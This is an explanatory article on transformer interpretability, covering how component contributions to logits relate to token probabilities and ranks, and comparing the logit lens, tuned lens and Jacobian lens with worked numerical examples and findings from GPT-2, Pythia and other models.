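# A token's final rank and the direction in which a layer changes its logit

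## How does a transformer's output become a ranking of tokens?

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens are ranked from highest logit to lowest, so the token at rank 1 is the top prediction. Researchers can also work out how much each internal part of the model raised or lowered a given logit. A part may lower the logit of the token that ends up at rank 1, or raise the logit of a token that ends up far down the ranking.

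The text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". On sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always scores the right name above the other one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. Three heads near the end of the model copy "Mary" into the prediction. The model predicts "Mary" even though two other late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" and write a vector that lowers its logit, or score. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these two heads with their outputs on a sentence with unrelated names, the lead of "Mary" over "John" grew.

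### A running sum

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector, the embedding, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small, the result then goes through twelve layers, each of which consists of an attention layer and an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, which processes the vector at each position separately). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every layer as computing an output from the current vector and adding it back to that vector. The paper calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

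Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has twelve heads, and the layer's output is itself a sum of one output vector per head. Ordinary code stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that cutting the matrix into one block per head and adding up the products gives exactly the same answer. An MLP layer likewise splits into neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector scaled by the neuron's activation. A component is any such part, whether a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. The final residual stream of GPT-2 small is therefore the sum of 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs, the two embeddings, and some constant bias vectors.

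Components add their outputs to a sum, so none can overwrite what another has written. If an early layer writes a vector that makes "Mary" likely, a later layer can remove it only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons read what earlier layers wrote and write out its negative. Subtraction by a late component is therefore normal in this architecture and does not by itself indicate a malfunction.

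### From the last vector to the logits

Two steps turn the final residual stream into logits. The first is the final normalisation, usually a variant of LayerNorm. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, a manual page for a software library that exposes a model's internal vectors, describes LayerNorm as four operations: subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by the root mean square of the result, multiply each entry by a learned number (the gain), and add a learned bias. The second step is the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector, called the unembedding direction, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding direction with the normalised residual stream, so the logit is high when the stream points strongly in that direction.

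Almost all of this is linear, which means that it applies to a sum term by term. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias all fold into neighbouring weights, and that only the division has to happen afresh for each input. With those parts folded in, the logit of token *t* is

$$z_t = \frac{1}{s}\sum_i c_i \cdot u_t + b_t$$

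Here $c_i$ is the vector that component *i* added to the residual stream (the embeddings and bias vectors also count as terms), and $u_t$ is the unembedding direction of *t*, with the gain and mean subtraction folded in. The normalisation divides by the scale $s$. The last term, $b_t$, is the total bias for the token and does not depend on the input. The formula has the same form for models that use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that does not subtract the mean.

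The whole residual stream at a given position has one scale, $s$, which depends on every component at once because it measures the spread of the entries in the total. Once the model has run, $s$ is a known number, so the result can still be written as a sum over components. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the usual method of treating the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the normalisation linear without changing the computed result. Since $s$ is positive, it can change the size of a component's term but not its sign.

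An example with invented numbers shows how the opening case can happen. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, $s$ is 10 and the bias terms are zero. The entries are dot products with each token's unembedding direction.

| Component | "Mary" | "John" | "them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy "Mary" | +70 | +5 | 0 |
| Head that lowers "Mary" | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | +110 | +105 | +95 |
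| Sum | 140 | 110 | 95 |
| Logit (sum divided by *s*) | 14.0 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

The lowering head reduces the logit of "Mary" by 4, but the final logit of "Mary" is still 3 higher than that of "John". Tokens are ranked by their column totals, and the largest total can include a negative entry.

### From logits to probabilities and ranks

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the vocabulary:

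$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

In the example this gives "Mary" about 94%, "John" 5% and "them" 1%. A higher logit always means a higher probability within the same list, so ranking by either gives the same order.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes no token's probability or rank. If all three logits go up by 5, the factor $e^5$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each probability and cancels. Only the differences between logits affect the prediction, so a component that adds 2 to every logit raises the logit of "Mary" without changing the prediction. It therefore helps to distinguish raising or lowering a token from promoting or suppressing it. Raising or lowering a token means changing its own logit, regardless of the others. Promoting or suppressing it means moving it up or down relative to a stated comparison, such as a named rival or the average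 token. By default, TransformerLens shifts the unembedding so that the logits average zero, to make components that add something to every logit less misleading. After that shift, a token's logit is already measured relative to the average token.

Dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps their order but changes the gaps between them, and so changes the probabilities. Halving the logits in the example lowers the probability of "Mary" from 94% to 75% and raises "John" to 17% and "them" to 8%, but the ranks stay the same.

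Real models seem to use something close to this. A neuron could write a vector at right angles to every unembedding direction. Its dot products with those directions would all be zero, but it would still increase $s$ and flatten the whole distribution. This is not exactly the same as dividing every logit by the same number, because $s$ does not divide $b_t$. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 small and Pythia 410M, another small language model, that act at least partly through LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues later retrained GPT-2 models to work without normalisation and found that these neurons were inactive, which fits that account.

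Rank also depends on which tokens are compared. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 between the correct name and the other name. On a single prompt, a margin of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name ranked above the other name 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%, so much of the probability went to tokens other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task as roughly 80%. This is presumably lower than 99.3% because the correct name has to outrank every other token in the vocabulary, not just one name.

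### Level, contribution and causal effect

The formula lets us ask three separate questions about a token and a component. Much confusion comes from using evidence about one question to answer another.

A token's level is its logit or rank at some point in the model. The logit lens measures it at an earlier layer by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream there. A component's contribution is its term in the sum, $c_i \cdot u_t / s$, which direct logit attribution computes. A component's causal effect is the difference its presence makes to the output. Ablation measures this effect by replacing the component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and then running the rest of the model.

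TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* has separate functions for the accumulated stream and for its individual terms, and its worked example for the accumulated stream shows why the separation matters. The example runs a tiny eight-layer model on the text "Why did the chicken cross the" and tracks the rank of "road", counting the top token as 1. The token ranks 4,443 before the first layer, 79 before the seventh, 388 after the seventh and 7 after the eighth. These ranks do not show whether the seventh layer raised or lowered the logit of "road", since it may have raised that logit but raised those of a few hundred other tokens by more.

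Another reason a component's contribution can differ from its causal effect is the shared scale $s$. Removing a component from the sum changes the spread of the residual stream, so $s$ changes for all the remaining terms. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues computed the contribution to the correct token's logit with $s$ held fixed, and compared it with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and let $s$ adjust. Across 1,000 text sequences, the average gap between the two figures was 49% of the average size of the true change (with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%). In the version of the model without normalisation, the gap was zero, as expected from the algebra. These averages don't show how often the two figures disagree in sign.

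The other reason is that later layers respond to earlier ones. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits the logits into a head's direct effect through the unembedding and its indirect effect through all the computation that follows, leaving out normalisation for simplicity. The head's contribution is only the direct part. Head 10.7 from the opening case shows how an indirect effect can arise. According to McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, it lowers the logit of a token that earlier components already predict and that also appears earlier in the text. If a researcher removes the heads that copy "Mary", head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" by less, so that logit falls by less than the copying heads' contributions would suggest. The discrepancy should be smaller for head 10.7 itself, because McDougall and colleagues found that most of its effect on the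 model's prediction error runs along the direct path to the logits.

Some studies measure a head's causal effect and its direct contribution to a logit separately. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) searched three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, for the head that most suppresses a wrongly repeated name. It replaced each head's output with an average, one head at a time, and picked the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name. It then measured what the chosen heads write in the direction of the repeated name's logit. The values were −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27, so the chosen head's contribution was negative in all three models. The selection procedure did not guarantee this result, because a head could have passed the same test by raising the correct name's logit or by changing what later layers do.

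## How can a token's logit, probability and rank move in different directions?

A component's contribution to a token's logit describes only the change to that logit, but the token's probability and rank also depend on what the component adds to every other token's logit. The component's effect on the prediction includes all of these changes, so looking at just one can mislead. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) tracks probabilities instead of raw logits because a token's logit can move in the opposite direction to its probability.

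### Three updates to the same four logits

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of four tokens is completing "The capital of France is". Before the last layer, the logits are 10 for "Paris", 7 for "London", 6 for "Rome" and 4 for "the". The last layer then adds one of three updates, listed here in the same order of tokens:

- Update A adds (−1, +0.5, −2, −3).
- Update B adds (−1, −3, −3, −3).
- Update C adds (0, +1, +3, 0).

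The numbers are invented, and the example holds the normalisation scale *s* fixed, although a real layer would change it too. Each cell below gives a token's logit, probability and rank.

| Token | Before | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 10 / 0.934 / 1 | 9 / 0.813 / 1 | 9 / 0.991 / 1 | 10 / 0.664 / 1 |
| "London" | 7 / 0.047 / 2 | 7.5 / 0.181 / 2 | 4 / 0.007 / 2 | 8 / 0.090 / 3 |
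| "Rome" | 6 / 0.017 / 3 | 4 / 0.005 / 3 | 3 / 0.002 / 3 | 9 / 0.244 / 2 |
| "the" | 4 / 0.002 / 4 | 1 / <0.001 / 4 | 1 / <0.001 / 4 | 4 / 0.002 / 4 |

Update A lowers both the logit and the probability of "Paris", but "Paris" still ranks first because its logit remains 1.5 above that of "London". Update B lowers the logit of "Paris" by the same amount, but its probability rises to 0.991 because the logit of every other token falls by 3.

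Under update C, the logit of "London" rises by 1 and its probability nearly doubles, but it drops from second place to third because the logit of "Rome" rises more and overtakes it. "Paris" loses more than a quarter of its probability although its logit doesn't change.

A token can also lose probability but rise in rank, if the top-ranked token loses even more and the lost probability spreads over many other tokens. However, a token with a probability above one half must be at rank 1.

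### The exact rule

Write $z_t$ for a token's logit before the update, $p_t$ for its probability and $d_t$ for the amount that the update adds. The new probability is

$$p'_t = \frac{e^{z_t+d_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+d_j}} = \frac{p_t\,e^{d_t}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{d_j}}$$

The second form comes from dividing the numerator and the denominator by the old softmax sum, which turns each $e^{z_j}$ into $p_j$. Taking logarithms gives

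$$\log p'_t - \log p_t = d_t - \log \sum_j p_j\,e^{d_j}$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it works as a threshold. A token gains probability if its logit change is above the threshold and loses probability if it is below. The threshold is −0.861 for update A, −1.059 for update B and +0.341 for update C. The logit of "Paris" changes by −1 in both A and B, so "Paris" loses probability in A and gains a little in B. In C, its logit does not change, so it loses probability.

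For small updates the threshold is close to a plain average of the logit changes, weighted by probability:

$$\log p'_t - \log p_t \approx d_t - \sum_j p_j\,d_j$$

*F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the same rule for the change in probability, with the right-hand side multiplied by $p_t$. For "Paris" under update B, the weighted average is 0.934 × (−1) + 0.066 × (−3) = −1.132, so the approximation predicts a gain of 0.132 in log-probability. The exact gain is 0.059, so the prediction has the right sign but is more than twice the exact gain. With an update one tenth as big, the predicted gain is 0.0132 and the exact gain is 0.0120.

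The approximation can overstate a token's gain but can't understate it, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents (Jensen's inequality). If the approximation predicts a loss, the token does lose probability, but a predicted gain from a large update needs checking with the exact formula.

An update that changes only two logits also changes the probabilities of the other tokens. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) shows that when a small step raises one token's logit and lowers another's by the same amount, the remaining tokens lose probability if the raised token was the more likely of the two, and gain probability if it was the less likely. In the example, adding 0.1 to the logit of "London" and subtracting 0.1 from that of "Paris" increases the probability of "Rome" from 1.71% to 1.87%.

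An influential earlier paper by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, left the threshold out. It split each MLP layer's output into the vectors that its neurons write. It states that a neuron increases a token's probability whenever its vector has a positive dot product with the token's vector, and decreases it when the dot product is negative. The derivation treats the softmax denominator as a constant, but the neuron changes the denominator too. The sign rule is therefore correct for the logit but can fail for the probability, as it does for "Paris" in update B.

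In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues collected 1,996 cases in which an MLP layer displaced the top-ranked token. The ten most dominant neurons gave these losing tokens a mean score of 0.1, against 1.3 for tokens that took first place and kept it. They infer that the losing tokens were probably not eliminated directly, which would mean that rivals overtook them. That seems plausible, but zero is not a neutral score for a raw logit. If the same neurons gave the average token a score of 1, a score of 0.1 would amount to suppression.

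### Promoted relative to what?

Logits have no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out. "This layer promotes Paris" is incomplete until it names a comparison, and different comparisons can give opposite answers about the same update:

| Change in | "Paris", update A | "Paris", update B | "London", update C |
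|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Logit minus the average token's | +0.375 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Margin over a named rival | −1.5 over "London", +1 over "Rome" | +2 over either | +1 over "Paris", −2 over "Rome" |
| Margin over the strongest rival | −1.5 | +2 | +1 |
| Log-probability | −0.139 | +0.059 | +0.659 |

The **raw logit** is the easiest measure to compute because it needs only one unembedding direction. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call it somewhat unprincipled because its baseline is arbitrary, but they find that it tends to work in practice.

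**Average token.** Subtracting the mean logit removes any shift shared by all tokens, but the mean counts every token equally, however unlikely it is. In update A, the mean falls by 1.375, mostly because of "Rome" and "the", which together held less than 2% of the probability. "Paris" rises relative to the mean but falls relative to the only other likely token. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, nearly all of the mean comes from tokens with very low probability.

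This comparison is practical because it doesn't require the logits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes that subtracting the mean log-probability from each log-probability gives the same numbers as subtracting the mean logit from each logit, so a full list of log-probabilities from a commercial model is enough.

A shift shared by all logits does matter in models that limit the size of their logits before the softmax, for example with $c\tanh(z/c)$, where $c$ is the cap. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) shows that adding a constant to every logit before this step changes the capped logits by unequal amounts. With a cap of 10, for example, logits of 10 and 7 become 7.6 and 6.0. Adding 5 to both beforehand gives 9.1 and 8.3, so the gap shrinks from 1.6 to 0.7. The tokens keep their order, but their probabilities change.

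The margin between a token and a named rival is the same in logits as in log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this margin as the log-odds that the model assigns to one name over the other. With the scale fixed, the margin also splits exactly into one term per component. Where measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the margin most, partly because it excludes components that raise both candidates, such as those that only make it likely that the next token is a name.

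A weakness of the margin is that it can grow either because the right answer's score rose or because the wrong answer's score fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this for activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its value from a run on another prompt. If the model starts out favouring the wrong answer, a replacement that only damages the model will flatten its predictions and so increase the right answer's margin. They recommend checking the two tokens separately.

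A token's margin over its strongest rival shows how close the token is to taking or losing first place, but the rival can change partway through. Before update C, the strongest rival of "Paris" is "London", whose logit is 3 lower. Afterwards it is "Rome", whose logit is 1 lower. The margin has shrunk by 2, although "Paris" lost 1 relative to "London" and 3 relative to "Rome". To split such a change into contributions from components, a researcher has to use the same rival throughout.

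A token's **log-probability** compares its logit with the logits of all the other tokens, giving the most weight to the likely ones. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and counts a token as promoted if its log-probability rises on average at the points where the adapted model produces it. The added amount can't define promotion by itself, because the same addition has different effects at different points in a text.

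Once a token is nearly certain, its log-probability can barely rise further. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise in probability from 99% to 99.9999%, which adds only 0.01 to the log-probability but requires a large change in the logits. The paper instead uses the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which compare a token with all other tokens combined. In update B, the log-odds of "Paris" rise by 2, while its log-probability rises by only 0.059.

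Some tasks have several acceptable tokens. If a sentence gives the year a war began and the model must fill in the year it ended, any later year is acceptable. For tasks like this, *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all acceptable two-digit year endings and subtracts the total for the unacceptable ones.

### Which quantity decides the output?

Greedy decoding always outputs the token with the highest logit, which is "Paris" after all three updates. Sampling draws each token with its softmax probability, so the updates affect it very differently. The model would output "Rome" about once in 58 draws before update C and about once in four draws after it.

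Training usually minimises a loss that, for each token of the training text, is minus the log-probability the model gave it. The change in loss is therefore the exact rule with its sign reversed. If the text continues with "Paris", update A increases the loss by 0.139 and update B reduces it by 0.059, though both lower the right answer's logit by 1. Training can therefore favour a component that lowers the right answer's logit, if it also lowers the rivals' logits enough.

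Probability determines sampling, but it is an uneven measure of a component's effect. Adding 2 to the logit of "the" in the starting position would raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.7%, while adding 2 to the logit of "London" would raise its probability from 4.7% to 26.5%. Heimersheim and Nanda say the same addition could change a probability by anywhere from 1 to 40 percentage points. Probability can also hide suppression, because a component that lowers the logit of an already unlikely token leaves its probability near zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probability can miss such negative components in some settings. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities, partly because probabilities help to separate changes specific to the answer tokens from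 changes across the whole vocabulary.

The choice of measure can change which layer appears to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures layer by layer in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The answer's rank jumps at about layer 15 and is insensitive to everything else. At about layer 17, a modest increase in the margin produces a jump in the probability. After that layer, the log-probability levels off, even though confidence can still grow.

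### "Has" against "have" in GPT-2 small

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, applied the named-rival comparison to a real sentence. GPT-2 small reads "A report about the Impressionists" and has to choose a verb. The singular "has" is correct because the subject is "report", but the nearest noun is plural. The model gets the number right:

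| Next token | Probability | Margin over the other verb |
|---|---|---|
| "has" | 2.2% | +3.1 |
| "have" | 0.1% | −3.1 |

The two columns agree, since a margin of 3.1 means one token is about 22 times as likely as the other. But the two verbs together hold only 2.3% of the probability, so we can't tell from the margin whether "has" is near rank 1.

An attention head's output is a sum of terms, one for each position it reads from. To find where the preference comes from, the researchers multiplied each term by the unembedding directions of "has" and "have" and subtracted one result from the other. They then traced the differences back to the input words, assuming that the vector at each position is a weighted mixture of those words. The resulting grid has a row for each of the twelve layers, with colour marking whether a word increased or decreased the lead of "has" in that layer. Summed over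 the layers, the grid shows that the model relies on "report", the word that grammatically determines the verb's form.

A cell coloured as an increase means only that "has" gained relative to "have". The layer may have raised "has", lowered "have", raised both but "has" more, or lowered both but "have" more. In the last case, "has" would have a lower logit but a bigger lead, like "Paris" in update B. The grid also can't show whether the layer raised the probability of "has", because that depends on the tokens that share the other 97.7% of the probability.

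Ferrando and colleagues describe one neuron's effect on both sides of the margin. After "this" or "that", as in "William described this", the neuron raises the logits of singular nouns such as "movie" and lowers those of plural nouns such as "movies".

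## What does the logit lens measure at an intermediate layer?

The logit lens treats an earlier layer as if it had been the last. A researcher records the residual stream at one position after layer *l* and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to it, which gives every token a logit:

$$z_t^{(l)} = \frac{1}{s_l}\,h_l\cdot u_t + b_t$$

The vector $h_l$ is the sum of the embeddings and everything the first $l$ layers add, and $s_l$ is the scale of that partial sum. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual logits.

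The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the method and tried it on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The post describes the lens as a view of what the model "believes" after each step of processing, and contrasts this with how the step updates that belief. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses. After the words "model with 175", taken from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the top token was "million" in earlier layers and a comma at the end. (The abstract continues with "billion".)

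The post also plots, across layers, the rank of the token that the model finally puts first, whether or not that token is correct. In most cases, this token was already among the leading candidates by the middle layers. But every trajectory ends at rank 1 by construction, and the plots leave out a token that ranked first at layer 30 but not at the final layer, so they can make predictions look more settled than they were.

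In one example, the token the model correctly predicted ranked poorly until the last few layers. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it as far as "when people say", so the next token was "plasma". The lens reads one position at a time, and nostalgebraist found that the stream at the first "plasma" preserved the word unusually well. Late layers presumably carried it from there to the end of the text. A poor rank at a middle layer therefore shows only that the information has not yet reached that position in a form the unembedding can read. The model may still hold it elsewhere.

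### Rank at a layer and the work of that layer

The logit lens measures the level of a token's logit at layer $l$, not the change that layer makes, because $h_l$ contains the embedding and everything the layers have written so far. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a cumulative reading of renormalised partial sums. If "Paris" ranks first at layer 20, that may be due to layer 12 or to the embedding.

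A token can even reach first place at a layer that lowered its logit. Suppose the lens gives "Paris" 9.0 and "London" 9.5 after layer 19. With the scale held fixed, layer 20 adds −1.0 to "Paris" and −3.0 to "London", leaving them at 8.0 and 6.5. "Paris" moves from second place to first because layer 20 lowered "London" more. Layer 20 did promote "Paris" relative to "London", but it would be wrong to conclude that it wrote "Paris" into the stream. In a real model, subtracting one layer's reading from the next doesn't fully isolate what the layer added to the logit, because the scale also changes between layers.

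The reading also leaves out all later layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make this explicit by writing the model's final output as a function of the stream at layer *l*:

$$\text{output} = \text{norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k>l} F_k\Big)\,W_U$$

Here $F_k$ is what layer *k* writes and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) therefore call the lens's readings pseudo-logits, meaning the model's prediction if nothing more were added to the stream.

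In the actual model, later layers always add something to the stream, and what they add depends on what is already there. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *PatchLens* that a token ranked first at layer 10 may lose its place later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. A middle-layer ranking is therefore a poor guide to what the model was "about to" output. If the right answer ranks first at a middle layer but not at the final one, that alone isn't evidence that late layers suppressed it.

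### When earlier layers use different coordinates

The formula also assumes that layer *l* represents "Paris" along the same direction as the last layer does. nostalgebraist points out that it may not, because a model could rotate the residual stream at every layer and undo the rotations before the end. Such a model could compute exactly the same outputs as GPT-2, but the lens would produce gibberish at the intermediate layers.

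Two things make the layers of a real model more likely to use similar coordinates. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so it can easily leave a vector unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But neither guarantees that every layer uses the same coordinates.

Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works badly for several models. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other openly released language models, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. The team also tested the lens for systematic bias by averaging its probabilities over a large sample of text and comparing the result with the average of the model's final probabilities. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the last layer does.

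They measured the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the KL divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, is 0.0068 bits.

A bias this large is a problem for rank trajectories. If the lens always underrates a token in early layers, that token will seem to rise in rank through the layers on every text, regardless of what those layers did to it.

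Part of the tilt may arise because the lens sets the later layers' outputs to zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the model can come to depend on that vector, which the lens leaves out. Belrose and colleagues also found that the pattern of variation in the stream drifts with depth. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with very large values appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation from then on. Even without those two dimensions, the pattern changes gradually from layer to layer.

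### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by transforming the stream before it applies the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + v_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ maps the coordinates of layer *l* to those of the last layer, and the vector $v_l$ approximates the average of what the later layers add. Each layer has its own pair, which Belrose and colleagues trained, with the model frozen, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the next token in the text, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that are absent from the model.

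The tuned lens has a much smaller tilt than the logit lens and predicts text better at intermediate layers. The team also checked whether it relies on the same directions in the stream as the model does. They searched for the directions that most affect the lens's output and replaced the stream's component along each with its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens also tended to most affect the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They saw no direction that strongly affected the lens but not the model.

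They also replaced the most important directions with their values from another text, and compared how the lens's output and the model's output moved. In Pythia 160M, the two outputs moved in more similar directions at later layers, and the agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These checks make the tuned lens better at predicting the output, but not at showing what a layer has written. Suppose layers 20 to 30 reliably turn an internal code for "capital of France" into the unembedding direction of "Paris". The matrix $A_{15}$ can learn that conversion. "Paris" would then rank high at layer 15 even though no layer had yet written anything in its direction. The tuned lens forecasts the final ranking, and its forecast includes what the later layers typically do.

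### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, object to the tuned lens for a related reason. In their tests on Anthropic's models, it tends to skip ahead to the output and miss the intermediate steps. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the stream at layer *l* would change the stream at the end, without training anything to match the output.

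A Jacobian is the matrix that answers this question. Each entry gives the change in one entry of the final vector per small change in one entry of the earlier vector. A Jacobian from a single text would mix the general meaning of a direction with its use in that text, so the method averages:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},n}}{\partial h_{l,m}}\right]$$

The average covers positions *m*, all positions *n* from *m* onwards, and a thousand texts. The lens multiplies the stream by $J_l$, then applies the usual normalisation and unembedding. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

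Since the average includes later positions, a high rank means that the stream contains something that tends to make the model produce the word now or later, so the word may not be a candidate for the next token. In one test, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word across a range of layers was "orange". In the final layers, it was "edly", the correct next piece of the word. "Orange" was probably never a serious candidate for the next token, so its fall from the top rank doesn't show that late layers suppressed it as one.

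Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. One prompt requires the model to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens recovered the hidden concept most reliably in all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The tuned lens did worst. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. The logit lens found both "Mars" and "red", but only in the later layers.

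The order reverses when the lenses are judged by how closely they match the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens matches it best, as its training would suggest. The Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network, though all three agree in the last few layers.

An informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium reported that the Jacobian lens had failed. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's own top token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Gurnee and colleagues report the same pattern for this kind of measure, so the result does little to refute them. A second result counts more against them. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to its intended use. The replication didn't test hidden intermediate concepts, and both models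 are very small, so it doesn't settle the main claim.

### Which tokens lead in the early layers?

The choice of lens can reverse a finding. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) gave four open models of up to 8 billion parameters passages from Wikipedia cut off at random points. They grouped each layer's top token by how common it is. Under the tuned lens, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Under the logit lens, most of the top tokens in early layers came from outside the thousand most frequent.

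The paper relies on the tuned lens here and concludes that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine. In Pythia-6.9B, almost 80% of the frequent tokens that ranked first at the first layer no longer ranked first at the last. The size of the rarer-token group explains the logit lens result. That group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a lens that can't decode a layer will mostly pick tokens from it.

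But the tuned lens itself could have produced the pattern it shows. It is trained to match the model's final distribution. If an early layer holds little information that helps with this, the lens minimizes its error by outputting the model's average prediction for every input, with common tokens at the top. That prediction would then come from the lens's constant vector $v_l$ rather than from the layer's output.

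Gupta and colleagues offer three arguments against such an artefact:

- They trained the lens in the same way at every layer, yet frequent tokens dominate only the early ones. This doesn't rule out the artefact, because a lens would fall back on the average only where the stream is uninformative.
- The tuned lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does. A lens that ignored the stream and always output the average would pass this test too.
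- They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers.

The retraining is the strongest of these, since a lens that had learned to output "the" should have stopped doing so. However, the test reduced the weight of only that token. If frequent tokens have similar unembedding directions, a constant vector that raises the logits of the other frequent tokens would also raise the logit of "the".

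Evidence from another model supports the artefact explanation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant vector from their tuned lens, its readings in roughly the first third of the model became almost identical to those of the logit lens. They conclude that the tuned lens does not use its input at those depths and that its advantage comes from the constant alone. Nobody seems to have run this test on the models that Gupta and colleagues used, though it would be easy. Until someone does, it seems safer to conclude that the early layers contain little that either lens can decode than that they promote frequent tokens.

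The same doubt affects another of the paper's results. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the model's eventual prediction reached rank 1 under the tuned lens. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" reached it at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at about layer 20. They infer that function words need less computation. But a lens that ranks "the" first by default will match the eventual prediction early whenever that prediction is "the", even if the model has not yet computed it.

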